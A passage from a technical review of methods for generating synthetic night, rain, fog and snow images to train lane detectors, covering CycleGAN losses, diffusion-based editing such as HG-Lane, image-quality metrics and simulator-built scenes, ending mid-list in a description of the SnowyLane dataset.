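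A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks with opposing objectives. The generator, G, turns a day photograph x into a night image G(x). The discriminator, D, receives real night photographs y as well as generated ones and outputs the probability that each is real. Both train on the same adversarial loss:

L_GAN = E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))]

E is the average over all images. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this value and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the value is about −0.21. If it gives every image 0.5, the value drops to −1.39. CycleGAN's discriminator scores overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels instead of the whole image, so it responds more to texture than to the layout of the road.

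The adversarial loss only rewards images that look like night. A generator could satisfy it by turning each day photograph into a convincing picture of some other street. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a second generator, F, which turns night into day, and added a cycle-consistency loss:

L_cyc = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. L_cyc is zero if translating every photograph to the other condition and back leaves it unchanged. The total loss is the sum of the adversarial losses for both directions and λ × L_cyc. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10.

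Liu and colleagues adapted CycleGAN to lane images and called the result SIM-CycleGAN. They selected 3,200 well-lit and 3,200 low-light photographs from CULane, with no pairs among them. They trained on three quarters of each set and kept the rest for testing. The trained generator then turned 13,000 well-lit photographs into low-light images, which kept the original lane labels.

SIM-CycleGAN's main change to CycleGAN is that it keeps the images' original proportions. It works at 820 by 295 pixels, half the width and height of a 1,640 by 590 CULane photograph. For comparison, an ordinary CycleGAN was also trained on images resized to 256 by 256. That resizing divides the width by more than six but the height by little more than two, so a lane line 12 pixels wide ends up about two pixels wide. CycleGAN's layers need dimensions divisible by four, and 295 is not, so SIM-CycleGAN's generator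 records each change of size as it downsamples the image and reverses it as it upsamples.

Liu and colleagues concede that "some details are not well handled" in the generated images. Small errors matter because a shift of just over two pixels in the half-size image equals the 4.3 pixels that F1@75 allows in the original.

### Why a lane line can move

Cycle consistency does not rule out such a shift. Zhang, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Translating and Segmenting Multimodal Medical Volumes*, proved this for heart scans, and the same argument applies to roads. Suppose G and F are perfectly consistent, so that F(G(x)) = x. Let T move everything in an image five pixels to the right, and let T⁻¹ move it back. Now define two new generators:

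G′(x) = T(G(x)) and F′(y) = F(T⁻¹(y))

Translating an image to night and back gives F′(G′(x)) = F(T⁻¹(T(G(x)))) = F(G(x)) = x. Every lane line in the night image is five pixels out of place, but translating back undoes the shift, so the cycle-consistency loss stays at zero. The adversarial loss need not rise either, because a road five pixels further to the right looks just as real. The same holds for any reversible distortion, including one that bends only part of the image.

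*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, 2020) showed more generally that many different translations can reach the lowest possible loss, and that networks can learn unwanted ones in practice. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the labels still fit the translated images.

Lane lines probably stay close to their original positions most of the time. The generator builds its output from the input image, and keeping edges where they are is usually the easiest thing for it to learn. Zhu and colleagues had little success with tasks that required changing shapes. However, nothing in the loss forces the generator to keep edges in place.

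The far dashes of a lane line may also fade into the dark in a night image, yet F has to restore them exactly. The two generators can learn to store the missing dashes as faint patterns that people cannot see, which keeps the loss low. A lane detector might then learn to use those patterns, which real night photographs do not contain. In *CycleGAN with Better Cycles*, Wang (2024) argues that requiring an exact pixel-by-pixel match causes some unrealistic images and proposes changes to this part of the loss.

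Lan, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *SUSTechGAN* that CycleGAN and two similar networks blurred even objects as large as vehicles in rain and night images, sometimes until the vehicles had almost disappeared. They added a term to the loss that penalises the generator when an object detector performs badly on its images. A version for lanes would run a lane detector on each generated image and penalise any departure from the labels. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with networks that outline the parts of the heart. Their measure of shape quality for generated CT scans rose only from 66.8% to 69.2%, so the extra term reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

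*Geometry-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping* (2018) offers another remedy, which needs no detector. It requires a known geometric change, such as a flip, to give the same result whether it is applied before or after translation. Suppose a generator moves every line five pixels to the right. Mirroring the photograph left to right and then translating it would put a line 10 pixels away from where translating first and then mirroring would put it, and the loss penalises the difference. A symmetrical distortion, such as widening the road equally on both sides, would pass a test based on mirroring.

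### Combining simulation, diffusion and an adversarial network

A simulator can provide the matched pairs that real roads cannot. *Enhancing Nighttime Vehicle Detection with Day-to-Night Style Transfer and Labeling-Free Augmentation* (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to create night scenes with headlight effects for a day-to-night translator. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) built a longer pipeline, SDG-DA, at Bosch.

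In SDG-DA, CARLA records a drive in clear weather and replays it in fog, rain and darkness with every vehicle and pedestrian in the same position. These images look artificial, so a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, uses a map of the objects in the scene to produce a version that looks more like a photograph. The diffusion model also generates snow, which CARLA lacks.

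The diffusion model sometimes invents or garbles objects, so the software blends its output with the simulator's image, using weights that depend on the type of object. The diffusion image counts for 10% in cars, where it is unreliable, and for 70% in painted road lines, so if the model misplaces a line, most of the error remains after blending. An adversarial network called DA-UNIT trains on the resulting pairs, with some real clear photographs mixed in, and then converts real clear photographs into bad-weather images.

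Shapiro and colleagues tested the images by training a network to label every pixel in road scenes. The table gives the network's mean IoU, averaged over object types, on real photographs from the ACDC dataset. For the second row, they used simple edits that need no trained generator, such as darkening an image for night or drawing short slanted lines for rain.

| Training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
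|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs only | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 78.57 | 75.09 |
| Clear plus simple edits | 83.32 | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 | 78.20 | 75.86 |
| Clear plus the final generated set | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 81.72 | 76.48 |
| Clear plus real bad-weather photographs | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.82 | 78.27 |

The generated set raised the overall score by 1.39 points, a little under half of what real bad-weather photographs added. Most of its advantage over simple edits came from clear weather. The results suggest that the elaborate pipeline added almost nothing beyond simple edits in the conditions it was built for, since the two were almost level in fog and snow, and the simple edits did slightly better in rain and at night.

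The final set also mixed simply edited images with images made without the adversarial network and images made without diffusion, so the result does not show what the full pipeline achieves. Neither this test nor a separate one with an object detector measured lane-line detection. In the object-detector test, the version without diffusion had the highest average precision of the synthetic sets, at 33.02, compared with 32.51 for simple edits and 36.43 for real bad-weather photographs.

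### Control, cost, realism and real images

An engineer can choose the amount of bad weather when adding it with a formula. Tremblay and colleagues rendered the same photographs with rain from 5 to 200 millimetres an hour and measured how each network's performance fell. CycleGAN produces one version of rain or night per photograph and has no setting for the strength of the effect.

Adding fog by formula also takes little computation, just one depth estimate and some arithmetic per pixel. Detailed rain takes much more. For rain falling at 100 millimetres an hour, the unoptimised software of Tremblay and colleagues needed about two minutes per image on one processor core. At that rate, generating 13,000 images, as many as Liu and colleagues did, would take 19 days. A GAN has to be trained first but then produces each image in a single pass. Lan and colleagues cite a finding that GANs need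 about a hundredth of the computation that diffusion models need to generate an image.

People tend to find GAN images more convincing than older physical rendering. Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people to rate the realism of rain images and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs averaged 0.77, CycleGAN's images 0.68 and physically rendered ones 0.44. But CycleGAN blurred whole images, probably because many of its training photographs had drops on the lens, and in one image it drew the reflection of a pole that did not exist. Physical methods have since improved. Tijink and colleagues asked 77 people to rank rainy images, and their own wet-road method beat a more recent GAN, even though they had removed the GAN's worst images beforehand.

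Physically rendered images were more useful for training than CycleGAN's more realistic ones. On real rain, an object detector scored 16.30 without extra training, 18.07 after training on CycleGAN's images and 19.68 after training on physically rendered ones. Using both methods together gave 19.73 but lowered the score in clear weather by about two points. The rainy test images came from only 15 scenes, so the ranking could change on other roads.

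The formula's clearest advantage is that it needs no photographs of the target weather, whereas a GAN needs thousands, although they can be unlabelled. Tremblay and colleagues trained theirs on 5,419 rainy images and could not train one for KITTI or Cityscapes, which contain no rain. The photographs can come from elsewhere, although ones of snow-covered roads are harder to find. In *Vision in adverse weather*, Teeti, Muşat and colleagues (2022) trained a CycleGAN on a YouTube video of London at night and used it to darken sunny images from a racing car. Training on the darkened images improved four of five cone detectors on real low-light images, by an average of 42.7 percentage points.

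Diffusion models reduce this need because they are already trained on very large image collections. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) adapts one to night scenes using a limited number of night images. It also warns that a translated image can look right while its pedestrians are distorted, displaced or missing, which makes the original labels unreliable.

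## Changing the weather in a labelled photograph with diffusion models

Because a diffusion model's training images come with captions, an engineer can describe the weather in words instead of collecting photographs of it. But the model may also redraw the road, including the lane lines.

Zhao and colleagues designed HG-Lane, the generator behind their bad-weather benchmark, to keep the lane lines where they are in the original photograph. It gives the diffusion model an outline drawing of that photograph with the labelled lane markings filled in. Results from similar methods for detecting objects or labelling pixels help show where HG-Lane's approach is strong or doubtful.

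### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts by ruining images. At each step t, the software shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little random noise. Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, give the standard form of this step, which amounts to:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

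Here ε is fresh random noise and βₜ sets how much of it the step adds. The steps compound, so the software can jump straight from the original image x₀ to any later one:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, with ᾱₜ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ)

If β stays at 0.02, the original image has a weight of 0.36 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 300, when hardly any of the street remains.

A neural network learns to reverse this. It receives a noisy image and the step number, predicts the noise ε̂, and improves by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the noise the software really added. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

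x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

An estimate made from heavy noise is poor, so the software moves only part of the way towards it and then predicts again. After a few dozen rounds it arrives at a clean image. Starting from pure noise produces a new scene, but starting from a photograph with moderate noise added keeps some of the photograph's layout. The right amount of noise is hard to choose when changing the weather, because too little leaves the sunshine in place and too much can alter the road.

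Most of the methods below use Stable Diffusion, which does all this on a compressed version of the image called a latent. An encoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 colour values, into four numbers, and a decoder turns the latent back into pixels at the end. According to *SynSHRP2* (2025), which presents a synthetic dataset of dangerous driving events, this compression greatly reduces computation.

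Lane labels need finer precision than the latent grid, because each block is eight pixels wide and F1@75 allows a shift of only 4.3 pixels at CULane's full resolution. The exact edge of a lane line therefore depends on how well the four numbers and the decoder preserve detail inside a block. CULane's image height of 590 pixels is also not a multiple of eight, so the software has to pad, crop or resize each photograph and adjust the labels to match.

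### Prompts, edge maps and editing instructions

A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, one for each word or part of a word. The denoising network combines them with the image through cross-attention:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q comes from the positions in the latent, K and V come from the prompt, and d is the number of entries in each vector being compared. Each position gets a weight for every word and combines the words' information according to those weights, so "snow" can affect the road and the sky differently.

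The prompt alone often has too weak an effect. Classifier-free guidance strengthens it by predicting the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerating the difference:

ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + s × [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

The guidance scale s controls the exaggeration. Suppose the network predicts 0.10 at some position without a prompt and 0.14 with "heavy snow". At a scale of 6, the software uses 0.10 + 6 × 0.04 = 0.34. The first prediction usually uses a negative prompt, which lists unwanted content, instead of no prompt. Gurbindo and colleagues warn that a higher scale changes the style more but may keep less of the original image.

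A text prompt cannot specify where a lane line runs to within a few pixels. ControlNet adds a second network that takes a drawing of the desired structure and feeds its output into the frozen diffusion model. One version uses the Canny edge detector, which draws thin white outlines on black where brightness changes sharply. The added network learns from images paired with their edge maps. The edge map still only influences each noise prediction, and no step compares the finished image with the map or corrects a line that has moved.

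*InstructPix2Pix* (2023) edits a photograph according to a written instruction such as "make it night". Its training examples include pairs of similar images, generated with a technique that can change one part of a picture while keeping the rest alike. Unlike an edge map, the photograph gives the network colours and textures to preserve as well as outlines.

The two ideas can be combined in a ControlNet that takes the photograph to edit as its input. Hugging Face's *Controlnet* page offers one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and HG-Lane uses a network of this type. Zhao and colleagues do not name the exact version, and their references for ControlNet and InstructPix2Pix are to papers on other editing methods. Anyone trying to reproduce their images has to guess which trained networks they used.

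### HG-Lane's control map

HG-Lane first combines three black-and-white maps of the original photograph. A contains the lane labels drawn as lines. M marks pixels whose colour falls within a range typical of lane paint. E is the Canny edge map. The combined control map is

C₀ = (A ⊙ M) ⊕ E

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the maps pixel by pixel, so A ⊙ M is 1 only where a labelled line overlaps paint-coloured pixels. The symbol ⊕ means "or" and adds every edge from the photograph.

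The multiplication matters because a CULane label continues through the gaps in a dashed line. The table shows ten pixels along the middle of such a line, from the end of one dash to the start of the next.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | paint | paint | paint | asphalt | asphalt | asphalt | asphalt | paint | paint | paint |
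| Label, A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paint colour, M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A ⊙ M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edges, E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Control map, C₀ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label plus edges, A ⊕ E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the labels directly to the edges would fill the gap, as the last row shows, and the diffusion model would then probably paint a solid line. The colour test keeps the gap empty. The label map also removes paint-coloured objects elsewhere, such as a white kerb, although their outlines remain in E.

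The formula works less well where paint is worn or hidden. CULane's annotators drew lines through such places, so A is 1, but a badly worn stretch fails the colour test. If it also has no edges, the control map is blank there and gives the diffusion model no indication of a line. A white van parked over a labelled line causes the opposite error. A and M are both 1 where the label crosses its bodywork, so the map contains a strip of lane paint on the side of the van.

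The edge map can also carry over hard shadows from the sunny original. Their outlines look the same in the map as those of markings, so they may become ruts or painted lines in a generated snow scene. The map also keeps the outlines of paint that real snow would bury. HG-Lane is therefore better suited to falling snow and partly covered roads than to the fully buried markings that the camera-based car failed on in the US track tests.

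The published equations use the same pair of thresholds for the colour test and the Canny edge detector. The colour test applies thresholds to pixel values, whereas Canny applies them to how sharply brightness changes, so someone repeating the work would probably have to set each pair separately.

### Two stages of denoising

The first stage creates the weather while following the control map. An encoder, Enc, compresses both the map and the original photograph x₀:

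c₀ = Enc(C₀) and z₀ = Enc(x₀)

The software adds noise to z₀ until it reaches the final noise level, zₜ at t = T. At each denoising step, the Canny ControlNet turns the control map and the current latent into control features f. The main network, U, uses them with the encoded prompt e to predict the noise, and the update rule R₁ removes some of it:

f = ControlNet(c₀, zₜ)

ε̂ₜ = U(zₜ, t, e, f)

zₜ₋₁ = R₁(zₜ, ε̂ₜ)

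The last step produces a clean latent, z₀⁽¹⁾. Since the noise has wiped out most of the photograph, the road layout in this latent comes mainly from the control map.

For snow, rain and fog, HG-Lane decodes z₀⁽¹⁾ into the final image. Zhao and colleagues found these images realistic enough, and they welcome some random detail there because it can become snowflakes or streaks of rain. At night and dusk the first stage kept the structure but did not get the lighting right, so those images go through a second stage:

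z₀′ = R₂(ControlNet(z₀⁽¹⁾, z₀), z₀⁽¹⁾, prompt)

This ControlNet is the InstructPix2Pix version. It receives the first stage's result and z₀, the latent of the original photograph, so it can restore details that the edge map left out. The prompt describes the lighting, for example a night scene with illuminated lanes. Zhao and colleagues compare the two stages to sketching a picture and then colouring it in.

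HG-Lane keeps all its networks frozen, so it needs no training images of bad weather. It ran on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, using 30 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 6.0 in both stages. Running it with different random seeds gives several versions to choose from.

The method needs no training, but generating the images still takes a lot of computation. Guidance requires two noise predictions per step, so a snow image takes 60 predictions and a night image, which has two stages, takes 120. Generating one version of each of the benchmark's 25,000 images, 5,000 for each of five conditions, would need about 2.1 million predictions, compared with 25,000 passes through a trained GAN.

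### The ablation and an unexplained drop

Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of HG-Lane by removing or rearranging them and training CLRNet on the resulting images. The table gives CLRNet's overall F1@50 on their benchmark. The last row shows the result when CLRNet was trained and validated on 4,000 ordinary photographs, with no generated images.

| Images used for training | F1@50 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.49 |
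| Both stages, no label mask in the control map | 86.81 |
| Edge-guided stage only | 64.01 |
| Both stages in reverse order | 62.56 |
| InstructPix2Pix stage only | 59.75 |
| No generated images | 68.74 |

Removing the label mask, A ⊙ M, lowered the overall score by 1.68 points. The edges alone evidently contained most of the lane information. This makes sense for clear daylight photographs, where painted dashes usually have sharp outlines. The mask may help more on roads with faint edges, but we cannot tell from the overall score.

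Three of the variants did worse than using no generated images. Zhao and colleagues blame image quality and show examples in which lane lines have disappeared. Training on such images could make a detector worse, because the labels mark lines that are no longer visible.

That explanation does not account for the size of the drop in the overall score, 24.48 points, when only the edge-guided stage remains. Snow, rain and fog images never go through the second stage, so removing it should affect only the night and dusk images.

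The category scores make the problem clearer. The full method scores 91.64 on normal images, 84.88 on snow, 85.30 on rain, 85.38 on fog, 91.59 on night and 91.99 on dusk. The average of these is almost the same as the overall score. If the first four scores stayed the same, night and dusk would have to average about 18 to bring the overall score down to 64.01. CLRNet scored 70.09 on night and 79.95 on dusk without training on any generated images.

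The score could be near 18 if each variant also supplied its own test images and the lane lines had vanished from the night and dusk ones. Alternatively, the ablation may have changed the snow, rain and fog images too, contrary to the method's description. Either way, the 24-point drop is a poor measure of what the second stage adds. A fair comparison would use the same test set for every variant and report each condition separately.

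The ablation does support using the published stage order for night and dusk. In the reverse order, the edge-guided stage runs after the lighting has been adjusted and can introduce new noise, which Zhao and colleagues compare to paint spilling over the lines of a sketch. The unexplained drop makes the size of that benefit uncertain too.

### Measuring image quality

Zhao and colleagues compared HG-Lane's images with those from CycleGAN, from Stable Diffusion and Flux.1, which generate images from text, and from PITI, which adapts a pretrained diffusion model to image translation.

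| Generator | F1@50 after training | FID (lower is better) | CLIP text score | Human rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-Lane | 88.49 | 80.1 | 0.23 | 4.15 ± 0.59 |
| CycleGAN | 81.49 | 99.8 | 0.22 | 3.75 ± 0.55 |
| Flux.1 | 70.04 | 120.3 | 0.21 | 2.50 ± 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion | 69.02 | 236.7 | 0.20 | 2.35 ± 0.75 |
| PITI | 58.50 | 390.5 | 0.16 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two collections of images. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of features. The measure then compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of those features for the real and generated collections:

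FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. Two collections with the same averages and covariances have an FID of zero, even if no image in one resembles any image in the other.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a network trained to place pictures and their captions close together in a shared space, and the score is the similarity between the image's position and the prompt's. Twenty people also rated how realistic the images looked.

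HG-Lane came first on every measure, although its lead over CycleGAN is modest. Their human ratings differ by 0.40, which is about 2.2 standard errors if the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across raters and the two sets of ratings are independent. That is reasonable evidence that raters preferred HG-Lane, but the table includes no ratings of real photographs to show how high a convincing image would score. Zhao and colleagues also do not say which real photographs they used for FID. If these showed clear weather, a generator could improve its score by changing the weather less.

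None of these image measures tests whether the lane lines stayed in place. If a generator shifted every line by five pixels, FID and the CLIP score would probably change very little, and a rater who never saw the original labels would have no reason to object. The detector's F1 score is more sensitive to such errors, but it also depends on how closely the training weather resembles the test weather.

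In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps between measures. They used six methods to add fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 clear-day photographs. Two were simple rule-based libraries, and the other four were general image editors: Flux Kontext from Black Forest Labs, Qwen Image Edit Plus from Alibaba, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google and GPT-Image-1 from OpenAI. Three vision-language models then compared each result with the original and accepted it only if the weather looked convincing and the rest of the scene had stayed the same.

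The judges accepted 94.8% of Qwen's images, 90.2% of Gemini's, 85.8% of OpenAI's and 62.6% of Flux Kontext's. They accepted only 26.3% of the images from the better rule-based library, but 61.7% of its fog images, which need little more than lower contrast and haze. Flux Kontext made night scenes so dark that the judges accepted only 17.6% of them.

For lane detection, the reasons for rejection matter more than the averages. When judges rejected an image from the best rule-based library, it was almost always because the weather looked false. Changed scene content was the only reason for 74.0% of rejections for the OpenAI editor and 66.7% for the Qwen editor. Multiplying these shares by the rejection rates suggests that judges objected solely to changed content in about 10% of all judgments on OpenAI's images and 3% on Qwen's. These figures do not measure the rate of label errors, because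 a judge looking at the whole picture could easily miss a line that had moved by a few pixels.

Ruck and colleagues also measured how far the images lay from real bad-weather photographs in CLIP's feature space. OpenAI's images were the closest overall, although the judges ranked them third. CLIP and the judges disagreed most about the night images. The judges accepted 95.8% of those from Gemini and from Qwen, but every method's night images were at least 65 times as far away as real night photographs were. The researchers suspect that CLIP's features mostly reflect overall brightness and colour and give too little weight to whether lamps and shadows are in sensible places. FID uses a different feature network, but it may have a similar weakness when comparing generated night scenes.

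### Fine-tuning and labels in other methods

HG-Lane needs neither fine-tuning nor new labels. Zhao and colleagues present this as an advantage over *WeatherDG* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which they say requires people to annotate its generated images. In fact, *WeatherDG* trains on those images without annotating them.

*WeatherDG* fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on crops from a single photograph in the Cityscapes dataset, linking them to a made-up word in the prompt. This trains the model to produce views from a car, because ordinary Stable Diffusion often produces artistic pictures or views from above. A chain of three language-model agents then writes detailed prompts about traffic, weather and light. The generated scenes are new, so no existing labels fit them.

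Qian and colleagues instead use unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a network learns from labelled daylight photographs and makes provisional labels for the generated scenes during training. This raised the mean IoU of one network, which labels every pixel by object type, from 46.3 to 60.2 on real bad-weather photographs from ACDC. With another adaptation method, detailed prompts raised the score from 50.8 to 53.3, whereas fine-tuning the generator had added only 0.9 points. Using more than about 1,000 generated images improved performance little.

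Provisional lane labels would be risky in the images where detectors need to improve. In snow, a detector could mistake a tyre track for a lane line, label it as one, and then train on its own mistake. Reusing the original photograph's labels avoids this as long as the generator preserves the road.

Another way to reuse labels is to fine-tune ControlNet on driving scenes. *SynDiff-AD* (2024) does so with semantic masks, which colour each region of an image by type, such as road, car or building. It adds captions describing weather and lighting that are rare in the original data. The same mask can both guide the generator and label the new image.

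A mask that marks the whole road as one region contains no lane lines. Noguchi (2026) notes in *AtteConDA* that *SynDiff-AD* itself reports missing lane markers and broken road markings. Noguchi's generator combines a semantic mask with edges and a depth map. Noguchi keeps Stable Diffusion frozen but uses 146,809 driving images to train the network that processes these inputs, so the method takes considerably more preparation than HG-Lane.

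Extra maps can conflict. Depth maps show the broad shape of the road, while edge maps show thin details such as paint, and combining them may distort both. Noguchi therefore added a module that selects the most useful map at each position. With the same amount of training, the module improved all four measures of how well the structure was preserved. HG-Lane avoids part of this conflict by putting its labels and edges into one map, but it has no depth map to stop the road surface changing shape between the edges.

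Noguchi also found that matching edges can be a misleading goal. A generator trained without existing ControlNet weights had a lower edge error than one that started from them (0.038 against 0.050), but it scored worse at preserving traffic objects (0.046 against 0.137). In one example image, it turned a car to face the other way and added buildings and distant traffic lights. Sharp edges in roughly the right places can give a good edge score even when the scene is wrong, so an edge comparison alone would be a weak check on HG-Lane's output.

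Fine-tuning on the target condition can help when some real examples exist. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* adapts SDXL-Turbo, a fast diffusion model, to generate its night scenes. In tests that used only synthetic night images for training, its changes to the generator reduced one detector's miss rate from 20.0% to 16.0% and another's from 19.0% to 18.0%. However, small movements that would spoil a lane label matter less for a box around a pedestrian.

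### Editing by instruction alone

The simplest procedure is to edit the photograph with a pretrained model and a written instruction, then keep the original labels. Gurbindo and colleagues did this with InstructPix2Pix to improve object detection. For fog, they used the instruction "Add dense fog to the image" with a guidance scale of 1.9 and 100 steps. For rain on real photographs, they first requested heavy rain at a scale of 1.35 for 250 steps, then drops on the lens at a scale of 2 for 200 steps. They kept the guidance low to limit invented content, and applied the two rain instructions one after the other because that had worked better than combining them.

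Even so, people had to remove images with missing objects or extreme effects. The team edited 4,247 photographs for each condition, and the table shows the share that was discarded. It also gives the average precision of two object detectors on real test photographs, before and after adding generated images to the training set. Both training sets were about the same size.

| Test condition | Generated images discarded | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv10, medium |
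|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | 0.635 → 0.728 | 0.375 → 0.372 |
| Fog | 30% | 0.429 → 0.449 | 0.255 → 0.256 |
| Night | 3% | 0.345 → 0.413 | 0.182 → 0.169 |
| Rain | 19% | 0.348 → 0.375 | 0.192 → 0.182 |
| Snow | 11% | 0.413 → 0.435 | 0.224 → 0.215 |

Faster R-CNN improved in every condition, but it gained most in clear weather, even though it had trained on only about half as many clear-weather photographs as before. Learning about fog or darkness cannot easily explain that gain. The generated images may have made training more varied generally, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. Gurbindo and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling the test photographs, which does not capture variation between training runs. YOLOv10 gained almost nothing in fog and did slightly worse in the other conditions.

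The discard rates are a concern for lane detection because the filtering targeted missing objects and extreme effects, which are easy to see. A fog image with every car present but one lane line bent would probably pass. *Diffusion-Based Image Augmentation for Semantic Segmentation in Outdoor Robotics* (2025) replaces manual filtering with a network that identifies regions from written descriptions, and uses it to reject invented content after a diffusion model has added snow to the ground. This saves labour, but checking broad regions still would not measure the position of a thin lane line.

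Newer editors accept more explicit instructions. *CLAP* (2026), a paper on software that plans a car's path directly from camera images, uses Qwen-Image-Edit to add rain and dusk. It prompts the editor to keep the viewpoint, road geometry and lane markings the same, and reuses the original path labels. These features stay the same only to the extent that the editor follows the prompt. Unlike HG-Lane's control map, the prompt gives the editor no separate record of which pixels contain lane paint.

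Shapiro and colleagues found that adding unfiltered diffusion images to the training data can make an object detector much worse. A detector trained on images from their simulator and real clear-weather photographs had an average precision of 29.89 on real test images. Adding raw output from a diffusion model guided by semantic masks reduced this to 20.61, while adding ControlNet output instead gave 29.46. The choice of generator made a large difference, but neither set of images helped. All three scores were below the 32.51 achieved with simple edits.

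One remedy is to train the generator to preserve the important parts of the scene. *RealWeather* (2026) changes the weather in driving videos and uses reinforcement learning to penalise changes to elements that matter for safety. It learns weather from real videos, then gradually replaces its early, artificial training inputs with more realistic ones it has generated. For lane detection, the penalty would have to apply even when a lane line moves by only a few pixels.

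## Generating scenes from known road geometry

A system can start with lane lines from a map or a simulator's road model and generate a matching picture, instead of editing a photograph and trying to keep its lane lines in place. The known lane positions serve as labels, so nobody has to draw them. A simulator builds the picture from 3D models, and the result usually looks artificial. Newer systems generate video with a diffusion model, which looks much more like real footage but may not put the lines exactly where the map has them.

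### Lane lines in a simulator

A simulator can store each lane line as a curve in three dimensions. To find where a point on the curve appears in the image, the software measures its position from the camera: X metres to the right, Y metres down and Z metres ahead. For a camera without lens distortion, the pixel coordinates are

u = f·X/Z + u₀ and v = f·Y/Z + v₀

Here f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. If f is 1,000, a line 1.75 metres to the left of the camera appears 175 pixels left of centre at a distance of 10 metres and 44 pixels left at 40 metres. The simulator uses the same virtual camera to draw the paint, so the label is correct even where snow hides the line.

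This works only if the lane line is a separate object. In *Synthetic-to-real domain adaptation for lane detection*, Garnett, Uziel and colleagues (2020) note that simulated worlds often include lanes only as part of the road's texture, a flat image laid over the surface, so there is no curve to export. Their General Motors team instead used a program that draws random roads, varying the layout and shape of the lanes but using few graphical assets. They made 50,000 images to match the camera of each of three real datasets, and making more did not raise accuracy.

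The table shows how well detectors then did on real photographs, measured by mean average precision. This score summarises precision and recall across confidence thresholds, and here it is also averaged over five limits on the position error, from 10 to 50 centimetres on the road.

| Training data | TuSimple | Llamas | 3DLanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 60.5 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| Simulated images translated by CycleGAN | 72.0 | 62.3 | 59.3 |
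| Simulated images, three adaptation methods combined | 77.1 | 66.0 | 59.5 |
| About 10% of the real labels | 74.4 | 60.1 | 56.9 |
| About 10% of the real labels plus simulated images | 77.5 | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| All the real labels | 81.1 | 73.2 | 74.5 |

Training on simulated images alone lowered lane detection scores by 21 to 25 points. Garnett and colleagues narrowed this domain gap with unlabelled real photographs. Using CycleGAN to make the simulated images look more real recovered over half of the lost points on TuSimple and Llamas, but only about a quarter on 3DLanes, the most varied dataset. Another method trained the network to tell whether the view of a real road had been turned five degrees left, five degrees right, or not at all. Cars usually point along their lane, so the network needs to find the lanes to do this.

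The remaining method compressed each photograph into a drawing that had to look like lane markings but still contain enough information to reconstruct the photograph's edges. The network partly got around these constraints by hiding extra information in the drawing, much as CycleGAN's generators can hide faint patterns in an image.

Real labeled photographs were far more useful per image than simulated ones. A model trained on a tenth of TuSimple's training set, only about 360 photographs, scored 14 points higher than one trained on 50,000 unadapted simulated images. Adding the simulated images to a tenth of the real training data still raised scores by three to five points on each dataset, so they were more useful as a supplement than as a replacement. Garnett and colleagues did not report results by weather. Simulated snow would also differ from real snow, which would widen the gap between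 simulated and real images.

### SnowyLane

*SnowyLane* contains 80,000 frames from the CARLA simulator showing roads in snow, the condition in which labelled photographs are scarcest. It rejects CARLA's own maps as unrealistic and uses a new one modelled on German rural roads. Software generated the road network, hills and trees, and placed ploughed snow along the roadside. An adjustable surface model added snow to the asphalt.

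A quarter of the frames show summer. The others divide equally among three levels of snow:

- **Low:** the markings are still visible on a wet road, and snow covers the surroundings.
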